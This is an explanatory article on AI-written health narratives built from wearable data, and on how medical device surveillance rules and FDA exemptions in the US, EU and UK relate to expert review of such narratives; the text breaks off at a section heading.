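# Expert review of AI-written health narratives: what medical device surveillance implies

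## AI-written health narratives and the call for expert review

Watches, rings and phones now record heart rate, sleep and movement around the clock, but most people who wear them have no training in reading the results. In the last few years, the companies that make these devices have added large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce written answers and summaries. The app gives the model a person's self-tracked data, meaning the health measurements and notes they collect about themselves, and the model writes a health narrative, an account of how the week went and what to try next.

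An AI-written health narrative can be wrong, and someone who needed help with the numbers would have trouble noticing. Researchers who study these tools therefore often ask for expert-in-the-loop review, meaning any arrangement in which a qualified person checks narratives and can change what users receive. A design can easily call for such review while leaving open what the expert sees, how many mistakes the expert finds and what happens afterwards.

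Post-market surveillance is medicine's established way of finding faults in devices after they are sold. It consists of duties to collect, assess and act on information about a device. This information includes complaints and mandatory reports to regulators of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and professionals judge what each report means. How much of this system could apply to AI-written health narratives, and whether it could make expert review more than a formality, depends first on how the narratives are produced.

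### How readings become a narrative

*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype that Google researchers built on the company's Gemini 2.0 models. When a user asks whether they are getting fitter, for example, the prototype first writes an analysis plan. The plan specifies which measurements will stand for fitness, such as daily steps and resting heart rate, what period to cover, how to handle gaps in the data and which averages or tests to compute. A second stage turns the plan into computer code and runs it, trying again if the code fails. Other parts of the prototype add medical context and shape the reply as a coach's advice. Commercial products may work differently, and some may give the readings to the model more directly. Any of them must still determine which metrics to use, over what period, what counts as unusual and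 how to explain it.

A hypothetical example shows where AI-written health narratives can go wrong. A 70-year-old user's resting heart rate has stayed between 56 and 60 beats per minute over the past three months. On Thursday, the user's watch was on its charger. On Sunday evening, the user asks the app how the week went.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
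| Resting heart rate (beats per minute) | 58 | 59 | 58 | no data | 66 | 67 | 68 |
| Sleep (hours) | 7.2 | 6.9 | 7.1 | no data | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

The question names no metric, so the system has to select which ones to discuss. If it selects only sleep and steps, the narrative omits heart rate and, with it, the most important information in the table. Sometimes the data connection determines what the narrative can include. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) cautions that some proprietary scores may not transfer from other apps, and that a connected record may still list a medication the person has stopped taking.

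The period matters just as much. If the system averages thirty days instead of seven, three high readings and 27 ordinary ones at 58 give an average of only 58.9, which hides the change. Choosing a suitable timeframe was a strong point of the Google prototype, whose plans earned 96% of the available marks for it.

The six recorded nights total 38 hours, an average of 6.3 per night. Code that treats the missing Thursday value as zero divides by seven instead and gets 5.4. The same error turns an average heart rate of 62.7 into 53.7, making it look as if the user's heart rate fell that week when it actually rose.

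Missing data of this sort caused problems for the models that Heydari and colleagues tested. Another LLM, used as an autorater, scored the analysis plans against a rubric written with data scientists. Plain Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 5.3% on checking whether enough data existed, and the full prototype scored 66.5%. When the team supplied a precise plan and asked only for code, the plain model passed 58.4% of the tests at the first attempt and the prototype 75.5%, rising to 79.0% after retries. Data-handling errors were the largest group, affecting 25.4% of the plain model's results and 11.0% of the prototype's. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.0, and the percentages have probably improved, but it is still informative that the plain model already did well at choosing statistical tests and very badly at noticing gaps in the data.

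Errors in simple averages may be the lesser concern with AI-written health narratives. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026) generated 35 LLM summaries of synthetic wearable data for seven made-up people and compared the averages in them with the true values. The averages were close, with some variability in minutes of physical activity.

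The last three readings, including Friday's 66, are within the usual adult range of 60 to 100 but well outside this user's own range over three months. A system using the adult range would find them unremarkable, and might even comment on Monday's 58, which is ordinary for this user.

In the last step, the model writes the narrative. It could easily write "Your heart rate rose because you slept badly" from this table, but the table doesn't support that claim. It shows only that both measurements changed on the same days. A fever, a new medicine, alcohol or a heart-rhythm problem could have caused both changes. A narrative can therefore give every figure correctly and still guess at the link between them. In a similar example, a reply from the Google prototype gives a deep-sleep share of 12.7%, below a recommended 20 to 25%, and a low "readiness" score, then says the two are probably related.

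The unsupported "because" is the only one of these errors visible in the finished text. A cardiologist who received only the narrative could object to that word but would have no way to spot the zero for Thursday or the thirty-day window.

### Products and their users

Narratives of this kind are past the prototype stage. OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to adults in the United States on July 23, 2026, after testing it with a limited group starting in January. Users can connect Apple Health, which stores readings from many watches and apps, along with supported medical records, and ask how sleep or activity relates to the rest of their lives. Schwartz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* that the feature reached Android phones in November.

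In May 2026, Google turned the Fitbit app into Google Health and made its Health Coach generally available to subscribers from $9.99 a month (*A new era for your health and wellness*, 2026). The coach runs on Gemini and can analyse medical records, according to Android Authority's *Google Health Coach is officially here to replace generic fitness advice* (2026). Oura, which makes a sensor ring, has offered all its members an LLM-based Advisor since 2025. It later added a women's health model that draws on each member's sleep, activity, stress and cycle data. IntoMobile, a technology site, lists Whoop and Garmin as rivals with similar AI coaches. Apple supplies data to these services through Apple Health, which both ChatGPT and Google's app can read.

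It is unclear how many people receive AI-written health narratives. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. That figure includes everyone who asks about a rash or a bill, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of people who have connected a wearable. Google's doesn't give the number of subscribers. Oura had 5.0 million paying members in 56 markets at the end of June 2026, double the number a year earlier, as Renaissance Capital (2026), a firm that follows stock-market listings, noted when the company filed to go public. All of those members can open the AI guidance, but it is unclear how many read it. A cautious estimate is that the audience is at least several million people and could grow to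 many times that, because the largest service already has the users and needs only their permission to read their data.

### The proposal of Dai and colleagues

People with heart disease are among those with the most to lose from a bad narrative. *Exploring Self-Tracking Practices of Older Adults with CVD* (Dai, Pakianathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of six men and two women with cardiovascular disease (CVD), aged 64 to 82, in Austria, Britain and Sweden. All had used a wearable for at least two months and had been diagnosed four to 24 years earlier. For seven days they kept an online diary of their activity and how they read their data, and sent in screenshots. The researchers collected no raw readings. After the diary week, they interviewed each participant for about an hour and introduced two chatbots, one of them a prototype for interpreting heart patients' data.

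The interviews yielded six themes. Participants had mixed emotions about their data. They had grown confident in interpreting it themselves, and they trusted their bodily sensations more than the device. They paid attention to some metrics and ignored others, discussed their readings with doctors and family, and were cautiously optimistic about AI as long as it did not replace human judgement.

One participant, a 73-year-old woman who was short of breath, checked the oxygen level on her device, saw that it was still high and decided to sit down and relax instead of seeking medical help. She may well have been right, but the episode shows that a number alone can influence whether a heart patient asks for care, and a fluent explanation attached to it could have more influence. Dai and colleagues cite false reassurance, and the delay in treatment that may follow, as a reason for oversight. Another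 participant, a 64-year-old man, suggested something close to this oversight. He preferred not to look at his data often, and imagined a tool that would message his cardiologist when it had "seen something" and then report back.

Dai and colleagues propose a chatbot that writes a plain-language summary if an anomaly persists, readings fall outside the person's baseline, or the user expresses worry. It then offers choices such as "queue for clinician review" or "save for next visit". It never diagnoses, always communicates uncertainty, and lets the user decide what to share. Clinicians answer later rather than in real time, which Dai and colleagues expect will limit the burden on staff. The clinicians' answers also help improve the model. The review mechanism comes from CataractBot, a chatbot for cataract patients that has experts check its answers.

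Dai and colleagues call such mechanisms "essential" but did not build or test one. Their eight interviews with fairly healthy, digitally competent people support the claim that some patients want a human overseeing the AI, but cannot show that a review queue would catch errors. The paper does not specify who the clinician would be, how soon an answer would come or what data the clinician would see, and it leaves building and evaluating LLM tools to future research.

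Every trigger except expressed worry also depends on the system's own calculation. In the invented week, three days above the personal range should send the case to the queue, but they do so only if the system kept heart rate among its metrics, looked at the right days and used the personal baseline. A mistake at any of those points removes both the warning from the narrative and the case from the queue, so the clinician never sees the cases in which the system went most wrong. Expressed worry depends on the user feeling uneasy, and a calm, well-written but mistaken narrative gives the user little reason to worry.

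### Three forms of review, and what makes review effective

Experts can review a narrative before or after the user receives it. In review before release, the app holds the text until an expert approves it. Only this form can keep a faulty narrative from the user altogether, but the user has to wait. In review after delivery, the user gets the text at once and an expert confirms or corrects it later, so the protection depends on what the user does in the meantime. In sample review, experts check a selection of texts to judge the system, and no human reads most users' narratives.

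The queue Dai and colleagues propose seems to be for reviewing selected cases after delivery, with the user's agreement. Oura may be heading towards something similar. In November 2026 it announced plans to buy Counsel Health for $625 million. *Oura makes bet on AI in healthcare with $625M Counsel Health buy* (Reuter, 2026) describes Counsel's service as one in which people message an AI chatbot about symptoms and can add a physician to the conversation. But a physician who joins on request does not necessarily check what the chatbot wrote earlier.

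OpenAI's arrangements are closer to sample review. Hundreds of physicians write realistic scenarios and the rubrics for scoring the model's answers, and physicians tested the health feature before launch. An OpenAI executive told reporters that the company's latest models correctly send people to emergency care more than 99% of the time in these evaluations. Fierce Healthcare also reported that, in the same week, a man in Florida sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT's advice in 2025 had delayed his treatment for a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. The allegation is unproven and concerns advice that predates the health feature. Still, good results on physician-written scenarios do not rule out such harm, because physicians do not check each answer before a user reads it.

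Any form of review works only if it meets four conditions. First, reviewers need the evidence as well as the text. In the invented week, that means the readings, the gap on Thursday, the period and the baseline. In the study by Pakianathan and colleagues, 16 health professionals had charts of a year of synthetic data beside the LLM's summaries. They valued the quick overview but worried about relying on it too much, so supplying the evidence does not guarantee that busy reviewers will use it.

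The second condition is therefore that reviewers detect faulty texts at a measured rate. This rate, called reviewer sensitivity, is the share of faulty texts that a reviewer recognises as faulty. A service that has not measured it can report how many narratives its clinicians approved but does not know how many errors they approved.

Reviewers also need the power to correct errors in time. Suppose 100 narratives contain a serious error. If 40 of them enter the review queue, reviewers recognise the error in half of those, and half of the corrections arrive before the user has acted, review protects ten people. Losses that are each tolerable on their own can leave a service with nominal review, which exists on paper but rarely changes what users receive, even if no one intended it.

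The fourth condition is feedback to the system. A clinician who spots the false zero for Thursday and rewrites the narrative helps only one user. The code will keep making the same error for everyone who leaves a watch on its charger for a day. Someone has to receive the clinician's finding, trace the error to the handling of missing data rather than the wording, look for other affected users and fix the code. Medical device makers are legally required to do this kind of work.

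## How a complaint about a medical device becomes a correction

Counting a missing day as zero would do more harm in a program that advises clinicians on drug doses. Suppose a US hospital's heart clinic uses such a program for patients on beta-blockers, which slow the heart. Every week the program averages each patient's resting heart rate from a home monitor and recommends a lower dose if the average is below 55 beats per minute. This is clinical decision support (CDS) software, which gives recommendations to help decide on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. US law exempts some CDS software from the rules for medical devices, but this example assumes that the rules cover the program.

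One patient has the same week of readings as the user in the earlier example, with Thursday missing. The program gets an average of 53.7 instead of 62.7 and recommends cutting the dose. A nurse sees that 53.7 can't be the average because it is lower than every reading on the screen, and leaves the dose as it was.

The nurse caught the fault only because the screen showed the readings beside the recommendation. In a clinic where staff see only the recommendation, the same fault could continue for months, and none of the steps below would begin.

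### Logging the complaint

The nurse phones the maker's support line. The call is a complaint even if the nurse never uses that word. ISO 13485, the international standard for quality systems at device companies, defines a complaint as any written, electronic or spoken communication alleging a deficiency in, among other things, a device's quality, usability, safety or performance. The support agent, who may have no medical training, has to recognise the call as a complaint. If the agent files it as a question about the display, the process ends before anyone qualified hears of it.

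US device makers have had to follow ISO 13485 since February 2, 2026, when a new quality regulation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took effect. The regulation incorporates the standard by reference (FDA, *Medical Devices; Quality Management System Regulation Technical Amendments*, 2025). Clause 8.2.2 of the standard requires procedures for recording and investigating complaints, and for deciding whether to notify regulators and whether to correct the product. A maker that chooses not to investigate must write down why. The US regulation also requires makers to keep records of how they reviewed, evaluated and investigated complaints (*Control of records*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations).

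The FDA seems to regard complaint records as close to the minimum any device maker needs. It exempts many low-risk devices, such as microscopes, from most of the quality regulation. The technical amendments revise 162 classification rules with such exemptions, and nearly all still require complaint records.

A maker that has already investigated a similar complaint does not have to investigate again, provided it records its reasons. For a widely used product, a thousand calls about missing days may need only one investigation. But someone has to judge whether the calls concern the same fault, and if they wrongly decide that they do, a second fault goes uninvestigated.

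### Deciding whether to report

A qualified employee now has to decide whether the maker must report the event to the FDA. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) requires a report when the maker has reasonable grounds to think that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that the device malfunctioned in a way likely to cause such harm if the malfunction happened again. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. Makers cannot dismiss a case as user error, because the regulation lists user error among the ways a device can contribute to harm.

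The nurse prevented any injury, so the decision depends on whether the program malfunctioned. The regulation defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include every claim in the labelling. If the manual says the program averages the recorded readings, dividing by seven is plainly a malfunction. If the manual mentions only "insights into heart-rate trends", the maker can more easily argue that nothing failed. A health narrative would probably be closer to the second case.

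The employee must then imagine a different patient, whose nurse accepts the lower dose, and judge whether serious injury is likely. It may well be if the patient has a dangerous rhythm disorder, but it probably isn't if the patient takes the drug for mildly raised blood pressure. Two competent doctors could disagree, and the regulation leaves the decision to the maker. The maker need not report if it has information that would lead a person qualified to make a medical judgement to reasonably conclude that serious harm is unlikely. Physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers all qualify.

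This is a form of expert review with a conflict of interest, since the company employs the expert and a report may attract lawsuits. Under the regulation, a report is not necessarily an admission of fault, which reduces the conflict slightly. The maker must also keep the information the expert used and a record of the deliberations. FDA staff may inspect and copy these records, so a decision not to report leaves evidence that an outsider can later question.

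Under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the maker has 30 calendar days to report after any employee learns of a reportable event. If the support agent leaves the nurse's call in a queue for three weeks, the medical reviewer has nine days left.

The limit falls to five work days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports. Trend analysis can reveal the need for action, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit*. One call about a strange average may look minor, but someone who reads twenty such calls together, all from clinics whose patients have patchy data, would have reason to suspect that the program is giving bad advice across the country.

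Importers have their own duties, set out in eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, and so do hospitals.

| Who | What they must report | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if repeated | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days in urgent cases |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and maker | 30 calendar days |
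| Importer | Malfunctions likely to cause either if repeated | Maker | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | Deaths | FDA and maker | 10 work days |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | Serious injuries | Maker, or FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 work days |
| Doctor's office, patient or consumer | Nothing, but may report voluntarily | FDA | None |

Hospitals and similar facilities also send the FDA annual summaries. Distributors must keep records of complaints but do not have to report them.

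In the invented case, no patient died or suffered a serious injury, so the hospital had no duty to report and the nurse's call was voluntary. An ordinary doctor's office would not have had to report even a death. People who read health narratives at home are also in the bottom row of the table, so if these rules applied to narratives, compulsory reporting would depend almost entirely on the company that runs the service.

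### Finding the cause and changing the program

Besides sending the report, the maker must investigate each event, evaluate its cause and try to obtain any missing information. An engineer at the invented company asks the hospital for the patient's readings, runs them through the program and reproduces the 53.7. With only the nurse's description, the engineer might have blamed the home monitor.

The maker must also classify the problem using the FDA's codes. The categories in openFDA, the agency's public data service, include "Computer Software Problem", "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings" and "Use of Device Problem". An employee could justify any of them here, and the choice affects which searches will later find the report.

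ISO 13485 requires makers to remove the cause of a fault without undue delay, check that the change creates no new problem and review whether it worked. The obvious change here is to average over only the days with readings. The maker should probably also set a minimum number of days, which a clinician has to choose, because a single reading is a poor guide to a week. A careful maker would then rerun old cases with missing days to find patients whose doses fell for no good reason.

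In US law, a correction is a change made to a device where it is used, and a removal is taking the device away. The term "recall" covers both, so a software update sent over the internet can be a recall even though no one returns a device. Under Part 806 of the federal device regulations, makers and importers must report a correction or removal to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it if its purpose is to reduce a health risk. If they judge that there is no such risk, they only have to keep a record justifying the decision not to report. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by how dangerous the fault is.

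Makers usually start recalls themselves. The FDA rarely forces one, according to *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*, a critical account from CEPR, a Washington think tank. A correction can also be small. On August 21, 2026, the FDA posted an early alert about software in GE HealthCare's Portrait patient-monitoring system, and by September 3 its list of device notices, *CDRH New*, included a correction in which the company updated the instructions for using the software. The invented maker could likewise start by telling clinics to check for missing days. Such a notice can go out quickly, but nurses would have to do the arithmetic themselves until the new code is ready.

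None of these rules sets a number of days for repairing the program. A maker could send every report on time while clinics kept using the faulty average. Such a delay matters even more for health narratives, because a user may act on one the same evening, so a complaint process of this kind would mostly protect later users.

### How reliably makers report

Makers often miss the 30-day limit. Alexander Everhart of Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues examined about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022 for a study in *The BMJ*. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, makers filed 71% on time, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days after learning of the event, and 9.1% later than that. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, so the share of late reports could be considerably higher.

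BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* found that reports were late more often for high-risk devices, where delay could do the most harm. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% were late for high-risk devices and 6.9% for low-risk ones. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports, which suggests that the problem is the habits of a few companies more than an impossible deadline.

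From 1997 to 2019, the FDA's alternative summary reporting programme let some device makers send periodic spreadsheets instead of individual reports. Makers reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*, and the public could not see them in the usual database.

The FDA ended its summary reporting programme in 2019. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a new *BMJ* study, which found that summary reporting had continued under exemptions the agency never published. In 57% of the summary reports, makers entered an adverse event "without identified device or use problem". In 11%, they wrongly indicated that the report covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. Grouping similar cases is a sensible way to handle a large volume of reports, but a summary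 that doesn't record what went wrong is of little use for tracing the cause.

### MAUDE and its planned replacement

The FDA publishes the device reports it receives in MAUDE, its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database. It receives over two million a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, as RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, noted in its coverage of Everhart's study. MAUDE's search page covers the last ten years and returns at most 500 results at a time, but researchers can download the full files.

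On March 11, 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports about drugs, vaccines, devices and other products. It planned to replace MAUDE with AEMS in May. On May 7, *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring* (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026) still described the arrival of device reports as a future event. MAUDE remained in use after the deadline. The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) appeared in mid-July, and openFDA's device data carried an update date of November 25. It is unclear how far the move to AEMS has progressed since the summer.

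The new system changes what outsiders can see more than what makers must do. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that reporting duties stay the same, apart from some changes to codes. If devices get the functions that AEMS already has for drugs, users will be able to chart the data and search back to 1986, and new reports will appear in near real time instead of monthly. The firm also expects more people to misread the data, a reasonable worry because readers could easily mistake a chart of report counts for a chart of harm.

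### Why a count of reports is not a rate of harm

The number of reports about a device depends on how many times people use it, how often a use leads to harm and what share of those harms someone reports:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

MAUDE supplies only the left-hand side. Two invented dosing programs show how misleading that can be.

| | Uses | Harms per use | Harms | Share reported | Reports |
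|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Program B | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 4% | 2 |

Program A has ten times as many reports, but a recommendation from Program B is ten times as likely to harm a patient. Someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that Program A is more dangerous. Comparing one program's reports over time is hardly more reliable. If reports about Program A double in a year, its advice may have become worse, it may have gained users, or a newspaper article may have prompted more nurses to call.

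FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate rates, follow changes in rates or compare devices, partly because events are under-reported and the frequency of device use is unknown. A report does not prove that the device caused the event. The number of events is also uncertain. MAUDE contains four records of one event if a hospital, a distributor, the maker and a patient all report it, and a single summary report may cover hundreds of events.

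Reports are still useful for finding faults. One clear account of the invented program giving an average lower than every reading is enough to reveal the fault, even if no one knows how often it occurs. It is harder to tell from reports whether a fault is common, whether a correction worked, or whether a product with few reports is safe.

A thermometer maker does not know how often its customers take their temperature, but a company that produces health narratives can easily count them, because its own servers can log every text. The share of problems that users report is harder to find, because it requires looking for problems that nobody reported. Suppose experts check a random 1,000 of a million narratives and find serious errors in ten. That suggests about 10,000 faulty narratives in total. If users complained about 50 of them, complaints captured roughly 0.5%. Complaints alone could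 not provide the estimate of 10,000, though it is too low if the experts miss errors, and it measures faulty texts, not injuries.

### Surveillance plans in the European Union and Britain

Article 83 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, requires manufacturers to actively and systematically gather and analyse data on a device throughout its lifetime. In the United States, the FDA can require similar studies for particular devices, but its general reporting system relies on others to report problems, and the agency itself calls that system passive.

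Under Article 84, the maker needs a written surveillance plan that covers how it will collect data and handle complaints. The plan also sets the indicators and threshold values that should lead the maker to reconsider whether the device's benefits still outweigh its risks. For the dosing program, one indicator could be how often clinicians reject a recommended dose reduction. If they normally reject 30 in every 1,000 and the figure rises to 90 after a software update, the maker has a reason to investigate even if no nurse has reported a problem.

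The plan must also either include post-market clinical follow-up, in which the maker collects clinical data on the device in ordinary use, or explain why follow-up is unnecessary. Here, the maker could track several hundred patients to see whether their heart rates stayed in a safe range after the program's advice. Such follow-up can detect harm that neither patient nor nurse connects with the program.

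Makers then have to report what they find. Under Article 85, makers of the lowest-risk devices must write a surveillance report and update it when necessary. Article 86 requires periodic safety update reports for the rest, at least every two years for the lower-middle risk class and every year for the two classes above it. The Article 86 reports must include sales volume, an estimate of the number and type of people using the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. They can therefore provide the number of uses, which MAUDE lacks.

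The deadlines for individual reports are shorter than in the United States. Under Article 87, makers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. An incident that might have led to serious harm also counts, so the nurse's near miss could qualify. Article 88 adds trend reporting. Makers must tell the authorities if less serious incidents become significantly more frequent or severe and the change could affect the balance of benefit and risk, even though no single incident would have required a report.

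New surveillance rules took effect in England, Scotland and Wales on June 16, 2025. They require a surveillance plan, periodic reports and trend reporting, and generally give manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

It is hard to tell whether the more active model finds more faults, partly because Europe has had no public database comparable to MAUDE. The model also relies on judgement earlier, since the maker chooses the indicators and thresholds before it knows what will go wrong. A plan that tracks crashes and rejected recommendations might catch the false zero, but would probably miss an unsupported causal claim in a narrative whose numbers are all correct.

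## Which health software the surveillance duties reach

The beta-blocker program in the hospital example was assumed to be a medical device. Whether it would be one under US law depends partly on what the nurse could see on the screen. If the program is not a device, its maker has no duty to log the nurse's call, investigate it or consider reporting it. Likewise, a company whose software writes health narratives for millions of people has no such duties if that software is not a device.

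### Four criteria for clinical decision support

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some CDS software out of the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, explains how the agency reads the four criteria in the law. The maker must intend the software:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a sample such as blood, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body;
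2. to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines;
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition;
4. to enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

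Software that fails any one of the four remains a device.

The first two criteria sort software by the data it uses. One glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while the readings of a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. The FDA counts multiple, sequential or repeated measurements as a pattern, which seems to include a week of resting heart rates. Its examples are less clear. Software that analyses the average daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease can be exempt, but software that analyses hourly heart rates cannot. The FDA considers a third program, which predicts hospital stays from daily heart rate and similar data, a device because its output is specific and urgent, and does not mention the first criterion. The agency acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling. The beta-blocker program uses one heart rate a day, which could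 count as either medical information or a pattern.

The third criterion covers advice to people licensed, registered or certified to provide health care. The software may offer them options, even in order of priority, but may not replace or direct their judgement.

### Review as a ground for exemption

The fourth criterion resembles expert-in-the-loop review, and the FDA describes what a reviewer needs. The software or its labelling should state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. It should list the data the software needs and the quality required, and explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm. For each patient, it should show the relevant facts and any missing, corrupted or unexpected data. In the lung disease example, the clinician learns how many days have no step count.

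A program is a device if its users cannot review the basis for its advice, even if the advice is good. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Its users are professionals with enough time to think, but they cannot tell which information the program took from the patient's record or which variables influenced the result, so they cannot review the basis for its suggestions.

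Suppose one version of the beta-blocker program displays only "reduce dose", and another displays the same advice beside the six readings, with Thursday marked as missing. The first version fails the fourth criterion and stays under the device rules. The second may pass, and if it also meets the other three criteria, its maker is exempt from those rules. Displaying the readings, which let the nurse catch the false average, would therefore also help exempt the maker from any duty to record the nurse's call.

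For this software, the prospect of human review is a reason to exempt the maker from surveillance rather than a part of surveillance. This is partly reasonable, because a clinician who checks the basis of a recommendation can treat it like a suggestion from a colleague or a textbook, and the law does not require adverse event reports about textbooks. But the criterion concerns whether the maker intends the software to make this checking possible. The FDA mentions usability testing only as something developers may need in some cases, and the exemption does not require anyone to measure how often clinicians check the basis or how many errors they catch. An exempt maker also has no duty to collect the complaints that would help show how well clinicians review the recommendations.

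The FDA takes into account automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. It distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because no prompt appeared. Because the bias grows when people have little time to consider other information, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, such as those in stroke or sepsis emergencies, cannot meet the fourth criterion. A clinician who must approve 200 routine narratives in a morning is also short of time, but no single decision is urgent, and it is unclear whether the FDA would count that kind of pressure.

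### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA issued its revised CDS guidance on January 6, 2026, and a corrected version on January 29. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Previously, exempt software could only offer a list of treatment recommendations, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Software that gives only one still fails the third criterion and is still legally a device. But the FDA now says it will not enforce the device requirements, a policy lawyers call enforcement discretion, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

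The policy's limits are fairly tight. A program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from the policy, but not if it predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours. A recommendation to "reduce dose" for a patient with a slow heart rate might not qualify either, because the clinician could also stop the drug or look for another cause.

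The treatment of urgency also changed. The January 29 correction deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions from the explanation of the criteria, and urgency now counts mainly under the fourth criterion, as a reason to doubt that a clinician has time to review. This changes the status of few products, since a sepsis alarm is a device under either reading. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the document is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from another law firm, calls the updates incremental.

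The FDA devotes little more than a paragraph of its guidance to consumer tools. It writes that software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, and that its existing policies apply. The agency promises more examples as such tools evolve. One example already in the guidance is an insulin-dose calculator for people with diabetes, which is a device partly because its user is not a professional.

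A company that sends health narratives to consumers cannot use the CDS exemption, however clearly it displays the data behind them, because its software is not advising health professionals. Adding "ask your doctor" does not change that. But if a clinician revises and approves each draft before the user sees it, the company could argue that the software advises a professional. The software would still have to meet the other criteria, and it could fail the first if it uses continuous data from a watch. If the argument succeeded, adding a reviewer would remove the company's duty to find out whether the review works.

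### The wellness policy

Most companies that produce health narratives rely on a different exemption. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also issued on January 6, covers products that promote a healthy lifestyle and pose little risk.

Part of this exemption is in the Cures Act, under which software is not a device if its maker intends it for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease. The rest comes from the FDA's enforcement discretion, which covers wellness hardware, as well as software that connects healthy habits with a chronic disease, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026). An app that tracks sleep without reference to a disease is not a device, but one that promotes sleep because it "may help living well with type 2 diabetes" may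 be a device for which the FDA does not enforce device requirements.

The FDA says it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to determine whether they are devices or, if they are, whether they comply with the requirements that apply before and after sale. Those requirements include the quality system rules, which cover complaint handling, and the rules on adverse event reports. The FDA states in a footnote that the guidance does not rescind any legal requirement. A company could therefore have a legal duty to log complaints, but the FDA does not plan to enforce it, so in practice the company decides whether to keep a complaint file. The FDA also says that a product's inclusion in the policy does not establish that the product is safe or effective.

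"Low risk" has a narrow meaning here. A product does not qualify if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could cause harm without specific controls. The FDA also recommends considering whether it actively regulates products of the same type. None of these criteria covers what a person might do after reading a mistaken explanation. The guidance accepts that recording exercise carries risks such as inaccuracy, but treats the technology as safe enough if the maker makes no claims about disease. *General Wellness or Medical Device?* (Sullivan, Shlesinger and colleagues, 2026) lists the policy's failure to address informational and behavioural risks as one of four gaps.

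The 2026 version also explains how the policy applies to wearables. A wellness product may now estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or heart rate variability with a non-invasive sensor. It may show trends and personal baselines, and relate them to sleep, activity, stress or recovery. It may not guide specific clinical action, claim medical-grade accuracy or refer to diagnostic thresholds. It may refer to specific diseases only in the permitted "may help" form (Roberts and Deoras, 2026, *Refresh on General Wellness*, FDA webinar slides).

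When readings fall outside the range suitable for wellness use, a wellness product may suggest that seeing a health professional could be helpful. But the notification must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, include a clinical threshold or form part of continuing alerts to manage a disease. These conditions keep the product from acting as a doctor, but they also prevent it from telling the user why the matter might be serious.

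### Three narratives on either side of the line

An app might write one of three sentences about the 70-year-old user whose resting heart rate rose from about 58 to 67 at the end of the week. The last sentence mentions atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke.

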